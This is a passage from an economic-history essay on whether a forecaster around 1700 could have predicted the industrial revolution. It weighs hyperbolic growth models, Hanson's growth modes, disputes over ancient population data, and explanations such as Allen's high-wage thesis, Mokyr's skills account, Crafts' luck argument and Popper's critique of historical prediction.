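A forecaster in 1750 could probably have detected this change in productivity growth. In that simplest version, random shocks move productivity by about 2 or 3 percent in a typical decade. Over 15 decades, they would shift average growth per decade by only 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, so average growth of 2 percent per decade would have been hard to explain by chance. The forecaster would then have known that something had changed about 150 years earlier, which neither the income figures nor the count of centuries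 showed.

But this forecaster would have needed the right method as well as the data. Clark estimated English productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues also changed their own figures as they improved their model. In 2021 they put growth at 4 percent a decade between 1600 and 1810, and in their 2023 draft at 3 percent a decade between 1600 and 1760.

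Even a forecaster who accepted the 2025 estimates would not have predicted the industrial revolution. The model includes the Malthusian mechanism, so steady productivity growth of μ per decade raises wages only up to a level given by

$$\ln\frac{W_{\text{final}}}{W_{\text{start}}} = \frac{\mu}{\alpha\gamma}$$

where γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. In a version that allows for people working more days in the year, productivity grew by 3 percent a decade after 1600, α was 0.49 and γ was 0.09. These numbers give 0.68, so wages would slowly double and then stop rising. That is one of Goldstone's efflorescences, drawn out over several centuries.

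Wages escaped this ceiling mainly because α, the weight of land in production, fell. In the main version of the model, it dropped from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, as the country turned to coal and steam. The evidence for this fall comes from rents. The online essay *Explosive growth from substitution* explains that population and capital grew so quickly after 1750 that land should have become much more expensive, but rents stayed nearly flat. If α is held constant in the model, productivity has to grow by 16 percent a decade after 1810, instead of 5 percent, to explain what happened to wages.

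With the lower weight of land and growth of 6 percent a decade, the ceiling on wages is 19 times the starting level instead of twice. But a forecaster in 1750 could not have extrapolated the fall in α, because the rents that reveal it had not yet been paid. The available signs were coal tonnage and engine performance, which were not in the record of wages and population.

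## Was the industrial revolution a continuation of a much longer trend?

The industrial revolution was partly a continuation of a longer trend. World output seems to have grown faster as it got bigger, so a forecaster in 1700 who extended that acceleration, rather than just the latest growth rate, would have expected growth to speed up. But in the nineteenth century, output rose faster than the older acceleration implied. The figures for ancient times are so poor that nobody can be sure growth was already speeding up before 1500.

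### More people, more ideas, more people

The best-known explanation for the acceleration starts from Malthus's idea that better methods increase the population rather than making people richer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added that more people have more ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Others can copy an invention without using it up. Better methods then support a still larger population, which invents even faster.

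The argument takes two steps of algebra. As in the wage equation, L is the number of people, A is productivity and α is the weight of land in production. A new term, g, measures how inventive each person is, and a dot stands for the change in a year:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = gL, \qquad \frac{\dot L}{L} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{g}{\alpha}\,L$$

In the first equation, productivity grows in proportion to the number of possible inventors. The second follows from holding income per head constant, as in the valley with the better plough. Together, the equations imply that when the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

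Kremer compared this with estimates of world population going back a million years, and found that annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. By that relationship, the population of 900 million in 1800 should have been growing by 0.47 percent a year, and the estimates put it at 0.58 percent. The close fit depends heavily on the twentieth century, when population and its growth rate were both at their highest. A separate test compared regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, developed technology faster. This supports the theory without relying on dates, but there were only a handful of such regions.

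In the simplest version of the theory, nobody ever gets richer, so someone who believed it in 1700 would have predicted only that the population would grow. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to grow, so inventions eventually come too fast for births to keep up, and income per head rises. That would have been a forecast of the third grade, lasting growth in incomes, and it needs little more than Malthus's premises and one about inventors. But Kremer knew the outcome when he built the model, and nobody in 1700 had put those premises together.

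### How the curve reaches infinity

Models of this kind share one equation, in which Y can be either population or output:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+b}$$

The growth rate is a times Y to the power b. If b is zero, the rate never changes, which is exponential growth. If b is above zero, the rate rises with size, which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer's simplest version has b equal to 1. The time that Y takes to double is

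$$t_{\text{double}} = \frac{1-2^{-b}}{ab\,Y^{b}}$$

so each doubling takes 2 to the power −b times as long as the one before.

Suppose that b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. Each doubling then takes 0.71 of the time of the last, so the second takes 707 years, the third 500 and the fourth 354. After ten doublings, about 3,300 years have passed and the next one takes 31 years. After twenty, the economy is a million times its original size and doubles in a year. The times add up to

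$$\frac{1000}{1-0.707} \approx 3{,}400 \text{ years}$$

and infinitely many doublings fit into that span.

Nothing real can become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before its result does. It is attractive because one rule produces both a long, almost flat stretch and a steep rise at the end. If the rule is right, we can explain the industrial revolution without a special cause.

### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

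In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve of this kind to world population. They had 24 estimates of past population to work from, according to Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*. With t as the year, the curve was

$$P = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

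The denominator reaches zero, and the predicted population becomes infinite, 87 percent of the way through 2026. The paper gave the date as Friday 13 November, "presumably in jest", as Kremer puts it.

That day has now passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. The table compares the formula with the population totals collected in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

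| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

The trend in world population broke well before the change was visible in the totals. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) points out that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. To match the formula, growth had to keep rising, to 1.9 percent by 1975 and 3.8 percent by 2000. Growth was too slow from about 1975, but the population was already larger than the formula predicted and did not fall below the prediction until about 1993, after thirty years above it.

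Growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Kremer lists several likely reasons, including longer education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children. For most of history, higher income had meant faster population growth, but at high incomes it came to mean slower growth. New ideas then stopped producing more people, which broke the feedback loop between population and ideas. Davidson, in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, dates the start of this break to the late nineteenth century, long before it showed in the world total.

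Kremer's fuller model includes this slowdown, but he published it 25 years after the peak. In 1960 the curve fitted many centuries of estimates, but it went wrong within about fifteen years. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the fit alone, but might have noticed, by asking why people have children, that families in rich countries had been shrinking for decades.

### A test that starts in 1700

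David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion (all in 1990 dollars).

He added random shocks to the equation, so each run of the model gives a different history. Growth takes off by 3000 BC in one run and still has not taken off by AD 5000 in others. His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, so each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the last. In runs that start from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

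On a suitably stretched graph, Roodman gets an almost straight line from the first farmers to the present, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions appearing as "gentle ripples". The forecasting project AI Impacts drew a cruder graph of the same kind and found the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) cautions, however, that the project had no considered view. Graphs like these can hide large departures from the trend. Roodman's horizontal axis measures the years left until 2047 and compresses those furthest from that date, so the 120 years from 1700 to 1820 take up only about 7 percent of its width.

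Roodman therefore also ran a back-test. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700, ran it forward to 1820 thousands of times, and checked where the real figure fell among the results. World output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile, so only one forecast in twenty was higher. He then added the 1820 figure to the data, forecast 1870, and repeated the process up to 2019. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those forecasts included early industrial growth. The four figures from 1990 onwards were all low in the range of forecasts.

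If the model were right, the outcomes at the 14 dates Roodman tested would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts. The chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile, anywhere in the series, is about 1 percent. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

The next table shows how large the departures were. It compares actual growth with the growth that Roodman's equation gives from the start of each period, using his preferred values and leaving out the shocks.

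| Period | Actual growth of world output, percent a year | Growth from the equation, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 to 1700 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1950 to 1990 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 1990 to 2019 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The years from 1700 to 1820 look ordinary here only because Roodman fitted these values to data up to 2019, which includes the growth that came later. From 1870 to 1990 growth was mostly about double the trend or more, and since then it has been half the trend. It is fair to say that a long enough record pointed towards the acceleration of the industrial revolution, but not towards growth as fast as the nineteenth century's.

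The model is weaker still on timing. When it starts from 10,000 BC, its median date for infinite output is 1527, but the standard error is more than 3,000 years. It can explain why growth took off at some point, but not why that happened in the eighteenth century rather than in the time of the pharaohs. It also treats the world as one economy, so it could not have been used to predict that the takeoff would begin in Britain.

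The equation does worst on income per head, which matters most for the third grade. Before 1800 world output grew mainly because the population grew, so a forecaster could have predicted its acceleration and still expected everyone to stay poor. When Roodman fitted the equation to income per head instead, the typical run exploded before 6600 BC. A single equation of this kind can't produce incomes that stay flat for thousands of years and then rise.

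Even the back-test relied partly on hindsight. Roodman kept the later figures out of each fit, but he and his predecessors had chosen a hyperbolic equation because they knew that growth had sped up. A statistician in 1700 would have had no particular reason to try one.

### Three modes instead of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, which he calls growth modes. In his account, a new mode begins as a tiny part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. For a long time it is too small to affect the total, but eventually it outgrows everything else and the whole economy speeds up to its pace. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) fits three modes to two million years of estimated output.

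| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. A model with these three growth modes misses the data by an average of 1.7 percent, while Hanson's best hyperbolic curve misses by 10 percent and goes to infinity in 2004. But the three-mode model has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier.

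Hanson's preferred version puts the halfway point of the change from farming to industry in 2020, which looks odd. The change is slow in this version because industry and farming help each other along. His formula implies that world output should be growing by 5.7 percent a year at the halfway point, but it grew by 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, so recent growth has been too slow for his model as well as for Roodman's. In a simpler version, which just adds the modes together, industry doubles every 15 years and takes over in 1903. But it needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to cover the period from 1730 to 1903. Hanson finds this extra mode hard to interpret, though it covers most of what people usually call the industrial revolution.

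Hanson then estimates how fast the economy would grow in a further mode. If growth sped up by the same factor as in one of the earlier jumps (he includes the jump from the growth of animal brains to hunting), the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If industry lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper.

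Three jumps are very little evidence to base a projection on, and the projection has changed considerably. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, projects that within a century or so the economy will be doubling every month or faster.

The same method would have given someone in 1700 a poor forecast. Hunting had lasted for 8.9 doublings. If farming lasted for as many, at 909 years each, industry would arrive in about the year 3200. Someone who believed in growth modes could have expected a great change eventually, but would have dated it fifteen centuries too late. They would also have predicted that the industrial economy would double every four to six years, which is close to the 6.3 years that Hanson fitted but much faster than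 the world economy has ever grown.

### Can the ancient figures decide it?

The smooth-acceleration and separate-modes accounts differ most in the thousands of years before 1500, where the figures are least reliable. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all use Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population estimates for the period after 10,000 BC. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones as writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

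The researcher Ben Garfinkel spent months on these sources and thinks they cannot support a claim of steady acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The figures for earlier periods are no better. Hanson took a population of half a million for about 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that multiplying the area and density in that paper gives nearly 10 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

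Errors much smaller than that would change the pattern. In Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,140 years from then until 1500, so growth sped up. But if there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed. One database of historical population gives an uncertainty of 75 percent either way for that date, so 255 million is well within range.

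Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering all the old figures according to their uncertainty, and the date when his projection reaches infinity moved by only three or four years. But this test shifts neighbouring figures in the same direction, so it mostly preserves the acceleration. It doesn't show what would happen if one century's estimate were too low and the next one's too high.

Garfinkel thinks that a single transition in the centuries around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as growth that has accelerated since the first farmers. Roodman's statistics don't settle this, because they mainly compare acceleration with a constant growth rate, which everyone already rejects. Garfinkel also argues that invention drove less of early growth than Kremer assumed, and that Kremer's model may not produce acceleration at all if one key number is updated with newer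 data.

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but he thought this removed one piece of evidence for steady acceleration without providing any against it. He also thought that we should favour acceleration when the evidence is unclear. A model with three separate growth rates and two changeover dates has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He argued that people take that model seriously mainly because they have always heard that farming and industry were revolutions, which is no more rigorous than the guesses about ancient population. The best data, from 1500 onwards, show growth speeding up over several centuries, not jumping once from one steady rate to another.

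Christiano is right that growth did not jump overnight, as the table of growth rates shows. But Garfinkel's transition can also last for centuries, and a slow transition would produce the same figures from 1500 to 1950. The two accounts differ more clearly on what came afterwards. Growth should level off after a single transition but keep rising on a hyperbolic curve. It has levelled off since about 1970. Christiano concedes that this is unlikely under continuous acceleration, though he adds that Hanson's modes also have trouble explaining it. He also agrees, provisionally, that the data are not good enough to show whether growth had been accelerating much in the period leading up to the industrial revolution.

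Studies of productivity in more recent centuries partly support the idea of distinct breaks. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts over time, not by a constant percentage, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that assuming equal amounts also gives better long-term forecasts than assuming a constant percentage. If these findings are right, percentage growth tends to fall between breaks, whereas on a hyperbolic curve it keeps rising.

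This dispute may matter less for thinking about the future than it seems. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that a series of growth modes also leaves room for another great acceleration this century, though he thinks it makes the case for one somewhat weaker. The dispute matters more for the forecaster in 1700, who could have seen a smooth curve in the record but not a new mode.

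### Two anchors

Anyone forecasting growth from the past still has to choose how far back to look. Halperin described two possible trends in November 2026. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the web. Over the longer run, the time world output takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years to a few decades. Halperin asks which trend a forecaster should use but doesn't choose between them.

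The two trends are in different quantities, so both can be real. World output grows when population grows, when poor countries catch up, and when the richest country gets richer. All three were happening for most of the twentieth century. If population stops growing and the poorer countries finish catching up, world growth will fall towards the American rate of 2 percent, unless that rate changes.

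Extending a constant growth rate and using Roodman's equation, in which growth accelerates, would each have given the better forecast in one of two tests. World output grew by about 0.19 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. Extending that rate gives $496 billion for 1820, while Roodman's equation gives $693 billion, much closer to the actual $741 billion. In 1990, extending the average rate since 1820 would have given $50 trillion for 2019, a third below the actual $74 trillion. The equation would have given $190 trillion, more than two and a half times the actual figure. Its accuracy for 1820 is also less impressive than it looks, because Roodman fitted its parameters to data up to 2019.

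## Did its causes make it predictable at all?

Nobody in 1700 could have worked out from the record of past growth that the industrial revolution would begin in Britain. Someone who knew its causes might have done better, but economic historians still disagree about what they were. The leading explanations are high wages and cheap coal, practical knowledge and skill, good institutions, and luck. A cause could help a forecaster only if it was visible beforehand and either new or peculiar to Britain. A forecaster who relied on a cause that Holland shared, or that England had had for centuries, would have predicted industrial revolutions that never happened.

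### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that people invented and bought machines where they were profitable. British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so British employers gained more than employers elsewhere by replacing workers with machines and fuel. The Roots of Progress' *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* reviews his figures. In the eighteenth century, wages in London and Amsterdam were more than twice those in other major cities. Workers there could buy about four times the bare necessities of life, while workers in Delhi or Beijing could afford little more than the necessities. Energy was cheapest around Newcastle, next to the coal mines.

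A spinning jenny with 24 spindles cost 134 days' earnings in Britain and 311 in France. Allen calculates that buying one returned 38 percent in England and 2.5 percent in France, and would have lost money in India. The French government promoted jennies, but French spinners were slow to adopt them. A mill like Arkwright's would have earned 9 percent in France, where businesses could earn 15 percent on other investments. After 1815, better machines raised the French return to 34 percent, and manufacturers there switched to them.

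Iron is a good test of whether the French lacked the money-saving motive or just the know-how. In the 1780s the French state helped pay for a coke-burning ironworks at Le Creusot, with advice from the Wilkinson brothers, who had built such furnaces in Staffordshire. But coal cost three-quarters more in France than in England, while charcoal cost less than half the English price. The works could not make cheap iron, and coke smelting did not succeed there until the 1830s.

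A traveller in 1700 could have compared wages and fuel prices and found that employers on the English coalfields had the strongest reason to replace muscle with coal. But nobody could have calculated the return on a spinning jenny before Hargreaves invented it. A forecaster can use prices to work out what an invention would be worth, but not whether anyone will come up with it.

High wages were also an unreliable sign. English workers had been well paid after the Black Death, but nobody built spinning machines then. In 1790 the farming writer Arthur Young remarked that labour is generally cheapest where it looks most expensive. If better-paid workers got more done, English labour was less expensive than daily wages suggest. Within England, the new textile machines spread in the lower-wage north, while the better-paid cloth districts of the south lost their industry. The dispute is still open.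 In *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, the blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), who generally doubts Allen's theory, ended up criticising its critics as much as Allen.

### Press gangs and threshing machines

It is hard to show that scarce labour led people to adopt machines, because the machines themselves may have driven the workers away. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026) therefore uses a shortage that came from outside the local economy, caused by the wars with France from 1793 to 1815, when the Royal Navy grew from about 16,000 sailors to 150,000.

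Large warships typically needed water 10 to 15 metres deep to anchor, so recruiting parties, including the press gangs that took men by force, could reach villages near deep water more easily than those on shallow estuaries. Voth and his colleagues compared places within 15 kilometres of the coast that were equally far from the shore but at different distances from deep water. They counted machines in newspaper advertisements for farm sales, nearly 4,900 in all. Tyler Smith's *Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (2026) describes two northern parishes of similar size. Lesbury, where the navy recruited, faced the deep North Sea, while North Ferriby was on the shallow Humber. Lesbury later had four labour-saving machines and North Ferriby had one.

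Where naval recruitment was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the number of labour-saving machines was 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations higher, which is a large effect. Machines that needed extra workers, such as turnip cutters, did not become more common in the same way, so farmers were not simply buying more machines of every kind. The effect seems to have been larger where there were more skilled mechanics.

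This is strong evidence that scarcity encouraged farmers to adopt machines that already existed. It is weaker evidence about why people invented them, or why Britain was ahead of France, since all the places compared were in one country. A forecaster could use the result to predict that farmers will buy machines if workers become scarce where machines are for sale and mechanics can maintain them. To apply it in 1700, the forecaster would have needed to foresee both the Napoleonic Wars and the threshing machine, which came into use only in the 1780s.

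### Watches, pistols and spades

Joel Mokyr puts more weight on the supply of inventions. In his account, educated Europeans came to believe that studying nature could make people richer, and scientists and manufacturers began to share what they knew. Britain also had unusually good craftsmen, who could turn a design into a working machine. In *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’* (2021), Mokyr estimates that these craftsmen made up only about 2 percent of the workforce and argues that they learned mostly through apprenticeship.

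Some signs of this skill were visible early. The real price of English watches fell by an average of 1.3 percent a year between 1685 and 1810, a rate that would have more than halved the price by 1750. Mokyr also cites an estimate that productivity in making pistols rose 1.1 percent a year from 1556 to 1706 relative to simple goods such as spades, a fivefold gain over the period. An observer in 1706 could have learned by comparing old and new prices for pistols and spades that precise metalwork had been improving for generations, even though incomes had hardly moved.

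But nobody in 1700 had a reason to connect watches with cotton yarn. Arkwright's water frame used brass gears to control the speed of its rollers, and clockmakers and watchmakers knew how to cut the gears. In 1771 he advertised in the Derby Mercury for two clockmakers, or others who understood "Tooth and Pinion well".

Britain's reputation for perfecting other countries' inventions was another sign. Mokyr's *Editor's Introduction* cites a Swiss cloth printer who remarked in 1766 that for a thing to be perfect, the French had to invent it and the English had to work it out. Daniel Defoe had expressed a similar view decades earlier. A forecaster who took the remark seriously might have expected Britain to lead in using new machines, whoever invented them.

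More general signs of an advanced society would have pointed to the wrong countries. The Dutch were literate, urban and used to markets, yet they were among the last in western Europe to take up modern manufacturing. Switzerland, a fairly remote highland economy with little coal or iron, had modern industries by 1850. Contact with science doesn't single out the inventors either. Allen studied 79 important British inventors of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and found links to Enlightenment science for only about half.

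### Parliament and property

Institutions were the easiest of these causes to see in 1700. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, and it became harder for the king to seize property or break promises to lenders. People could therefore invest with less fear of losing what they built. Rivals already recognised Britain's strength in trade, its navy and its productive farms by about 1700, according to O’Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*

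A forecaster could reasonably have predicted from these signs that Britain would become richer and more powerful, but the signs gave no reason to expect engines or factories. The Dutch had enjoyed secure property and good credit for longer, and their growth had stalled. Mokyr thinks Britain's political institutions, though foreign thinkers envied them, "seem inadequate as an explanation". He has similar doubts about the profits of empire and slavery, because several European countries took part in the Atlantic trade and France's sugar colonies were more productive than Britain's.

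It was also hard to tell which institutions were good for growth. O'Brien points out that English landowners got their large, secure estates partly by seizing church and common land and shutting out small farmers. A visitor could have taken these events as evidence either that property in England was safe or that it was unsafe.

### Would Britain win again?

All these explanations start from the fact that Britain came first and look for something in Britain to account for it. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts objected to this in a 1977 article. An earlier version, *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (Crafts 1975), compares the problem to a football match. In the 1932–33 season, Walsall, a third-division club, beat Arsenal, that season's league champions, 2–0 in the FA Cup. Nobody concludes that Walsall was the better team, meaning the one that would have won most of a long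 series of matches.

There is no league table for industrial revolutions, because there was only one first case. Historians could therefore mistake a handicap for an advantage, just because Britain had it and Britain won. Crafts thought Britain's superiority was unproven and that the figures did not make it obvious. He quoted these estimates, which the economic historian Walt Rostow had collected:

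| | France 1700 | France 1780 | Britain 1700 | Britain 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Cotton used, million pounds | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Iron output, thousand tons | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Foreign trade, £ million | 9 | 22 | 13 | 23 |
| Income per head, 1700 = 100 | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

Britain was ahead per person in cotton, iron and trade throughout, but France was growing faster in all three. France also granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century, and at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s French inventors came close to building something like the spinning jenny.

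Suppose that in each year Britain had a chance b of making the decisive inventions and France a chance f. If we ignore the tiny chance that both succeed in the same year,

$$P(\text{Britain first}) = \frac{b}{b+f}, \qquad \text{expected wait} = \frac{1}{b+f}$$

If Britain's chance of success each year was 1.0 percent and France's was 0.8 percent, Britain would come first only 56 percent of the time, and the expected wait until one of them succeeded would be about 56 years. A forecaster in 1700 who somehow knew these chances could have given an 84 percent probability that one of the two countries would succeed by 1800, but would have had a 44 percent chance of being wrong in predicting that Britain would be first.

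Crafts therefore separated the question of why the industrial revolution happened in the eighteenth century from the question of why it happened in England, which historians tend to treat as one. He suggested that in 1700 it might have been almost certain that somebody would make the inventions within a century, even if it was uncertain who would make them first. For the inventions to be 99 percent likely within a century, the combined yearly chance would have to be about 4.5 percent, two and a half times the figure in the example.

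He went slightly too far in saying that we can infer nothing from the result. Suppose one country had a 1.0 percent chance and the other 0.8 percent, and we start out undecided about which was which. Britain's victory should raise our confidence that Britain had the better chance from 50 to 56 percent. If the better-placed country had three times the other's chance, our confidence should rise to 75 percent.

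Rostow rejected the argument in a 1978 comment titled "No Random Walk". He had earlier written that Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of its entrepreneurs. More people trying means more chances to succeed, so this is a good reason to give Britain a higher yearly chance, but it doesn't make the outcome certain. Crafts defended his approach in a short reply, *Entrepreneurship and a Probabilistic View of the British Industrial Revolution* (1978).

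The historian David Landes objected more broadly in a 1994 lecture. According to Mokyr's summary, he insisted that big processes need big causes, and thought it unrealistic that small early differences could grow into a wide gap. He returned to the subject in *Some further thoughts on accident in history* (Landes 1995). But small differences do grow this way in some models. *Understanding growth in Europe 1700–1870* (2009) describes one by Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti, in which a few lucky investments make a country rich enough to spread its risks and keep investing. Two identical countries can end up far apart because one was lucky in the first round.

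Mokyr's own reply to Crafts is better. A coin that comes up heads once needs no explanation, but if it comes up heads dozens of times, we should examine it. By 1830 Britain led in industries from papermaking to chemicals. If it had an independent 56 percent chance of leading in each of ten industries, it would lead in all ten only 0.3 percent of the time. But the industries were not fully independent, since success in one trained mechanics and paid for machines in others. Britain also didn't originate every major invention. It produced about 44 percent of them between 1750 and 1825, and took chlorine bleaching, the Jacquard loom and food canning from the Continent. It succeeded more consistently at putting inventions to use, which fits Mokyr's emphasis on skill.

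In *Why England?*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, one of the economists behind the navy study, set up a computer model to match the English economy in 1700 and its path to 1850, then ran it with figures for other countries. France industrialised faster than Britain in less than 25 percent of the runs. These odds are only as reliable as the model, which was fitted to what happened in England, but they still leave a fair amount to luck. Crafts (1995), in *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?*, later accepted that growth theorists could easily identify higher growth potential in Britain than in France, but wrote that the timing of the acceleration "remains elusive".

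### Bound to happen, but when?

Which country industrialised first may matter little in the long run. The economist Chris Blattman suggests that 50 or even 200 years is a short time in the history of technology, and that if a tree had fallen on the inventor of the steam engine, China might have industrialised first. He expects historians to reply that the steam engine had several inventors, which would make pure luck a weaker explanation and make it more likely that somebody would have built an engine.

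The sociologist Robert Merton collected many cases of people making the same discovery independently and concluded that innovations become "virtually inevitable" once enough knowledge has accumulated and people are working on the problem. He also found that people could have made some discoveries generations or even centuries earlier. British ironmasters, for instance, spent half a century looking for a good way to make wrought iron with coal.

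Some economists have built models in which a late take-off is certain even without a special trigger. Oded Galor and David Weil published the best-known one in 2000, as part of what economists call unified growth theory. As in Kremer's model, a growing population speeds up invention. In Galor and Weil's model, parents also choose between having more children and educating fewer of them better. While technology barely changes, schooling is not worth its cost, so parents choose more children. Eventually technology changes fast enough to make schooling worth its cost. Parents then have smaller families, educated people invent faster still, and income per head keeps rising.

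In a model where incomes stay flat for thousands of years before they take off, a long flat record is only weak evidence that they will stay flat. A forecaster would do better to watch schooling. The share of English adults who could sign their names rose from about 6 percent in 1500 to 53 percent in 1800. But literacy was about as high elsewhere in north-western Europe, and most British engineers of the period learned their trade without going to university.

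Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, leave out schools and almost everything else. In their model, people tinker with existing goods and sometimes combine them into a new one, as they later combined gliders and petrol engines into aeroplanes. If M is the number of kinds of goods, then

$$M_{t+1}-M_t = P\left[\alpha_1 M_t+\alpha_2\binom{M_t}{2}+\alpha_3\binom{M_t}{3}+\alpha_4\binom{M_t}{4}\right]$$

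The terms in tall brackets count the possible pairs, threes and fours. The constants P and the α's set the chance that a given combination yields something useful.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods can form 210 combinations of four, and a hundred goods can form about 3.9 million. Suppose for simplicity that every combination of up to four goods has a one in 10,000 chance per century of producing a new good. People who start with ten goods wait on average 2,600 years for the eleventh. They need about 8,900 years to reach twenty goods, but only another 1,100 to reach a hundred. By then a new good appears about every three months.

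Koppl and colleagues conclude that the take-off would come "with probability one", but that its arrival in England around 1800 was largely an accident. In their model, bad rulers lower P, which delays the take-off but doesn't prevent it as long as P stays above zero. They mention a Roman story in which an artisan shows Caesar an unbreakable glass cup, and Caesar has him killed to protect the price of gold.

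"Eventually" could be a very long time. In the example above, cutting the chance of success by a tenth delays the hundredth good by about 1,100 years, and nobody could measure that chance to within a tenth. Even someone who knew it exactly would typically misjudge the date by about 3,700 years, because so much depends on luck with the first few goods. The uncertainty shrinks as the take-off approaches. Once there are thirty goods, the hundredth is on average about 320 years away, give or take 70. So a forecaster in 1700 who believed in such a model would have learned more from counting the tools and trades that existed then than from a longer history of incomes.

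The certainty comes from assuming that people never run short of anything and that they try the same share of possible combinations however many there are. In reality, a few thousand mechanics could try only a tiny share of several million combinations. If the model limited how much people can try, the number of goods would grow more slowly and might never explode.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific means. The core of his argument, from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has two premises and a conclusion:

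1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The industrial revolution fits Popper's first premise well, since it depended on new ways to spin, smelt and make power. But some of what happened followed from people adopting methods they already knew, as farmers did when the navy took their labourers. Popper meant his conclusion to cover history only as far as new knowledge shapes it, and he accepted that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under given conditions.

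Popper supported the second premise by arguing that we cannot know today what we shall only discover tomorrow. Anyone who had predicted the separate condenser in full detail in 1750 would have invented it before Watt. This argument is right about complete descriptions, but people can foresee part of an invention. Huygens knew what a light engine would do and what obstacles remained, even though he didn't know how to build a good one.

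A stronger reply is that we can foresee that knowledge will grow without foreseeing what people will learn. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone who had seen watch prices fall for decades could expect watchmakers to keep finding better methods without being able to name one. Condorcet made this kind of prediction, and he was right about incomes although he said nothing about steam.

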